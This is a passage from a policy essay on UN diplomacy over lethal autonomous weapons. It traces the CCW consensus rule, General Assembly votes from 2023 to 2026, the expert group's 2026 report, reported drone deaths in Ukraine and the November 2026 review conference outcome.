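Shortly before the review conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) said states could avoid the veto by negotiating in a stand-alone process or through the UN General Assembly.

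In a stand-alone process, one government or a small group invites the others to a series of conferences. The participants set their own rules and usually commit themselves to the goal at the start, so opponents can stay away but cannot block a treaty. Campaigners had two precedents, and both followed a failure in the CCW. In May 1996 CCW states tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October Canada invited governments to sign a ban within about a year, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions after the CCW's review conference of November 2006 failed to agree on negotiations. States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin 18 months later.

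In the General Assembly, a majority of states can vote to open treaty negotiations. Resolutions to do so begin in the First Committee, which is "not beholden to consensus" (Acheson 2022, *Working for Peace at the First Committee*). According to *Out of the sandbox, into the world* (Acheson 2021), the committee had last launched treaty negotiations in 2016, on a ban on nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, and 122 states adopted the treaty in July 2017, with one vote against and one abstention.

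Either route would also have let in more countries. In a later essay, SIPRI counted 127 parties to the CCW, compared with 193 members of the General Assembly. The Assembly could also consider human rights and the risk of escalation, which CCW discussions tend to leave out because the CCW is a treaty of humanitarian law.

### The vote on the Arms Trade Treaty

States negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty under a consensus rule but adopted it by vote. The United States agreed in 2009 to support negotiations on condition that they worked by consensus. A month-long UN conference in July 2012 ended without a treaty after the United States and then Russia asked for more time. At a second conference, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the finished text. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The same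 three states voted against it, and Russia, China and India abstained.

No known text by Pytlak cites the Arms Trade Treaty as a model for autonomous weapons, although she had worked on it for Control Arms. Acheson made the comparison in November 2022, listing the arms trade and nuclear ban treaties as successes of the "democratic" General Assembly, and the bans on mines and cluster munitions as successes of independent processes.

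The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than Acheson drew from it. In 2013 the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after three states blocked consensus, but almost every government had already accepted the text, including the United States, the largest arms exporter. The long search for consensus had helped by producing a text that the US government could vote for. Nine years later, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had a draft protocol from eleven states and no agreed text. A vote can overcome three objectors at the end of a negotiation, but it is less certain to help when several major military powers do not want the negotiation to start.

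### What states would lose by leaving the CCW

In an essay written after October 2024, four researchers at SIPRI described the drawbacks of moving the debate out of the CCW. The CCW is one of the few forums where the major powers still discuss arms control, and many states may see its consensus rule and limited scope as advantages. Some states would feel less committed to the outcome of a process they had not chosen. Parallel talks could duplicate work or produce incompatible rules, and smaller delegations might struggle to attend them all. States might even have to reopen the definition of an autonomous weapon, on which the expert group had spent years. The researchers also doubted that another forum would escape the political tensions that had paralysed the CCW.

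Their most serious point, close to Trumbull's, is that a treaty would have limited effect without the large military powers, which are the most likely to develop and export the weapons. Palestine and Sierra Leone told the review conference that countries of the global south would suffer most from autonomous weapons. If so, a treaty among those countries would bar them from using the weapons but give them no legal protection from states that had not joined.

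Supporters reply that a treaty also changes the behaviour of states that never join, because it sets a standard and stigmatises the weapon. The mine ban is their best evidence. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the legal trade in antipersonnel mines nearly stopped, and the United States used almost none after 1991. But the stigma was weakest where governments thought they most needed mines. Russia has laid them across large parts of Ukraine, the United States decided in 2024 to supply them to Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty.

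Stigma would probably work less well against autonomous weapons than against mines. Autonomous weapons are much harder to identify from outside, so a government that used them would have less reason to fear being exposed and shamed.

A treaty without the great powers could still be useful, judging by a remark Nakamitsu made at the Austrian conference. She noted that only a few states possess nuclear weapons, but that private companies develop the technology behind autonomous weapons and many others can obtain it. A treaty could stop many middle-sized states from buying or building autonomous weapons and oblige them to control the companies on their territory.

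The objection also depends on states being able to get a treaty with the major powers by staying in the CCW, and by the end of 2022 there was little sign that they could. For the near future, the realistic choice was between a treaty without Russia and no treaty. The United States, however, was still discussing the substance in Geneva and might have stopped if others had left. The record of these two years is therefore a stronger argument against finishing a treaty in the CCW than against drafting one there.

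### The joint statement of October 2022

Many governments used both forums rather than choose between them. On 21 October 2022, four weeks before the annual CCW meeting, Austria read a joint statement to the First Committee for 70 states. The states raised humanitarian, legal, security and ethical concerns about autonomous weapons and called for internationally agreed rules and limits.

The 70 signatories included the United States and the United Kingdom, which both opposed a treaty, so the group did not ask the General Assembly to open negotiations. The signatories also referred to human control, judgement and involvement together, so that no government had to give up its preferred term. Russia and China did not sign, but in the First Committee neither could stop the others from putting a common position on record.

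## What happened from 2023 to 2026

Pytlak has published little on autonomous weapons since leaving WILPF. Her latest known publication to touch on them is the First Committee Briefing Book of 2023, a guide for delegates that she wrote with several other people, so it doesn't show what she herself thought. Her work on UN cyber diplomacy at the Stimson Center must often involve decisions by consensus, but no known text signed by her discusses the consensus rule in cyber talks or compares those talks with the ones in Geneva. Later events can therefore test the case she made in signed texts between 2018 and 2022, though she may no longer make it in the same form.

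### Four votes in the General Assembly

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new law on autonomous weapons. Guterres wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Austria then introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. Stop Killer Robots noted that the resolution built on a joint statement 70 states had made the year before. The conflict news site Atlas of Wars pointed out that the resolution did not call for negotiations. Three more followed, one each year.

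| Date | Body | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution set in motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | General Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states and others |
| 2 December 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | An appeal to the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations |
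| 29 October 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | An appeal to the CCW's parties to move on to negotiations |

The 2026 figure comes from the First Committee, which votes some weeks before the full Assembly, so it is best compared with earlier committee votes. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports a committee vote of 161 to 3 in 2024, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports one of 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, in November 2025. Support was therefore very broad from the start and has hardly grown.

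The consultations of 12 and 13 May 2025 were the first UN talks on autonomous weapons in which every state could take part. Human Rights Watch reported that officials from 96 countries attended. But the talks were informal, lasted only two days, and had no mandate under the 2024 resolution to negotiate a treaty.

The sponsors chose not to ask the Assembly to open negotiations, though a majority vote would have been enough. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the draft of that year's resolution, lists 21 sponsors, including Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, which are among the treaty's most committed supporters. The sponsors probably wanted the largest possible majority and did not want to give the military powers a reason to leave the Geneva talks. In 2025 and 2026 they went further and asked for progress towards negotiations, but addressed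 the request to the CCW, where a single state could block it.

States could also vote for these resolutions without supporting a treaty. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. At least 33 of the 163 states that voted yes two months later were not among them.

Moderate wording no longer wins over the United States. It signed the joint statement in 2022. In October 2026 it voted against the resolution, as did Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus, while China abstained, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The US government had supported a related resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed it in 2025. It said then that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology, according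 to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. If the US objects to international regulation of AI in itself, softer wording will not remove the objection, and the sponsors have less reason to keep their resolutions mild.

### The draft text in Geneva

In November 2023 the CCW's states parties told the expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its ...". Elements are the parts of an agreement, such as a definition, prohibitions and duties. The instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary document. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the decision did not require states to negotiate a protocol.

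The group's new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote the elements into a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of comments. Delegates could now debate one text instead of rival papers. At the September 2025 session, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, over 70 countries held this position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

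Delegates discussed human control in terms of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase combined "judgment", the word the United States preferred, with "control", the word campaigners wanted, and left the amount of control to depend on the circumstances. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025.

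By 2026 the draft also contained a definition of the weapons and four paragraphs of prohibitions. In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC called the definition workable and asked states not to narrow it. The chair told Reuters in March that progress was urgently needed, although the text would not bind anyone even if every state accepted it (Le Poidevin, 2026).

### The report of September 2026

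The expert group adopted its final report by consensus at a session that began on 4 September and ended early the next day. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of a weapon and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. This description excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and when to strike it.

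The measures in the report resemble those the campaign proposed in 2019. According to 日本時事新聞, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and set suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. They should make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable the weapon. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

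Russia, the United States and some other states got many provisions removed from the draft report, including several with wide support. According to Human Rights Watch, the removed text included references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The report also covers only humanitarian law, whereas the draft referred to international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, and counted 76 states in favour of starting them. Seventy of these were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

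Most of the losses were in the prohibitions half of the two-tier approach. The report keeps the duties on users in general terms, but it contains few prohibitions beyond what humanitarian law already forbids. The ICRC told the review conference that the group had been unable to agree on the content of prohibitions and had fallen back on general rules of law. The report includes neither a ban on unpredictable weapons, which had broad support, nor a ban on weapons that target people.

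An operator who released the truck drone from the earlier example over 500 square kilometres for a day would probably fail the report's standard, though the report gives no more figures than the campaign did. An operator who loaded a target profile for the human body and had the drone search a small area for half an hour might well meet it. Of the three aims Acheson and Pytlak set for a treaty in June 2022, the report includes some version of human control and of responsibility but omits the strong ethical standards.

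The September session also weakens the case for drafting a treaty in Geneva and adopting it elsewhere. The consensus rule applied to the drafting too, and states gave up much of the content to reach unanimity. States that negotiate elsewhere would do better to start from the chair's summer draft than from the text everyone accepted.

### Two accounts of deaths in Ukraine

While delegates argued over the text, reports appeared that drones had killed people with no operator steering them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) summarised two of these reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article published three days before the review conference.

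In about 2024, a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and described the method as "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" within the chosen area. That claim about AI seems to rest largely on his own account, and a company that sells such drones has an interest in making it. The summary also doesn't include the target profile, so it is unclear whether the drones were targeting people, vehicles or anything that moved.

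The better-supported account is of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Forensic analysis showed that it had been flying without a link to an operator and steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. It appears to have killed them by crashing on its way to the tanks, not by targeting people.

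A ban on targeting people would therefore not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone. The relevant rules are the positive obligations, especially limits on where a weapon may operate and the duty to keep a way of stopping it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds a gap in the September report. It covers human control before and during deployment, but once jamming or distance cuts the link, people can control the weapon only through decisions made before launch. The report calls for a means of stopping the weapon only where feasible, and an army can claim that this is never feasible on a jammed front. He also doubts that a court would convict a commander whose weapon caused deaths nobody had foreseen, because international criminal law requires intent. He objects that the report gives no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

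Remotely piloted drones have caused far more casualties than these two incidents. News coverage often conflates such drones with autonomous weapons. For example, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) presents drone attacks in Ukraine, Sudan and elsewhere as a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, but gives no evidence that software selected the targets in most of them. The total number of drone deaths is therefore a poor guide to the number caused by autonomous weapons.

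### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, did not agree to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is still undecided.

Governments had arrived with different plans. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year, after 25 days of meetings. Early in the week, most states supported a third plan, which set a deadline of 2028 for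 the protocol.

Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. States never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they talked informally all week.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate then shrank. Løvold openly sympathises with the treaty's supporters and reports some closed-door exchanges second-hand, but the wording of the final decision fits the account. By Thursday evening, all the working parts of the 2028 proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. On Friday, a "framework protocol" appeared, a term few delegates understood. Overnight it became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding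 elements".

At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer required the instrument to be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Both terms had been removed by half past three.

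On this account, Russia alone blocked the last compromise, but the majority had already given up the binding protocol to satisfy both the United States and Russia. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

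The expert group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the states parties in 2028. It must work out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and whether the law needs developing, then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "at least" remained a possibility, with a short deadline. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

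The new mandate is some progress. The 2021 mandate was to elaborate "possible measures", the 2023 mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is to produce the instrument itself. But the group has to agree by consensus on the recommendation about legal form, so Russia or the United States can block a protocol in 2028 as they did in 2026. The decision gives neither country a reason to change its position before then.

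### A negotiating conference under Article 8

Stop Killer Robots had prepared for this outcome. Its August briefing cited Article 8 of the CCW, under which a state or group of states can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal to negotiate a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agree (65 or more, by the campaign's count), the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states, including those outside the CCW.

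The procedure would remove the veto from the decision to start negotiations, where it has done the most damage. There also appears to be enough support, since 70 parties had backed negotiations by September. But some of them may have had in mind negotiations that the major powers would join, and might hesitate to write to the Secretary-General in favour of a conference that Russia and the United States opposed. Objectors that did attend could insist that the conference adopt any protocol by consensus, which would bring the veto back at the end.

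Supporters could also leave the CCW. Løvold concluded that serious states would now have to. Rauf thought more of them were prepared to do so, but expected their choice to depend on what the expert group produces in 2027 and 2028. If Rauf is right, the new mandate has delayed both a treaty inside the CCW and a process outside it by two years.

### Blanchard's objection to "ban or bust"

Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, thinks the dispute over whether to have a treaty has itself held back the talks. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, written before the review conference, he argued that governments are weighing several separate questions. They disagree about how restrictive rules should be and whether the rules should cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm. They also disagree about whether a treaty, a political commitment or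 continued dialogue would do most to change behaviour. Some want a comprehensive agreement at once because a modest one might prevent a better one, while others see even a non-binding text as a step towards later law.

Blanchard thinks public debate at the UN hides these differences because speaking time is short, governments keep their policymaking confidential, and negotiators leave things out on purpose. States may therefore agree on more than they realise. He admits that a franker debate could instead reveal so many disagreements that a common position becomes harder to find. He asks governments to be open about their aims so that they can find out which is true.

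Pytlak's position was less absolute than the one Blanchard criticises, since even in 2018 she granted that the alternatives to a prohibition had merit. Treaty supporters as a group have also accepted many partial steps. They agreed to the guiding principles of 2019, spent three years working on elements of an undefined instrument, and brought mild resolutions to the General Assembly.

The treaty's supporters have a stronger reply in what happened on the night of 20 November. By two in the morning the majority had stopped insisting on a treaty and was offering much the kind of intermediate result that Blanchard recommends, an instrument whose legal force states would settle later. Russia refused even that. Blanchard's article also described the coming decision as a vote. The treaty's supporters would very likely have won a vote, but the CCW decides by consensus.

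Blanchard's argument works better against the United States' position than against Russia's. The US government did propose a detailed plan for voluntary rules, and if the largest military power applied them from 2029, they might protect some people sooner than a protocol it never joined. Supporters of a treaty lose nothing by accepting such rules as an interim measure, provided the rules don't become the reason for putting off a binding text. The American proposal, with its report due in 2031, gave them little assurance that this wouldn't happen.
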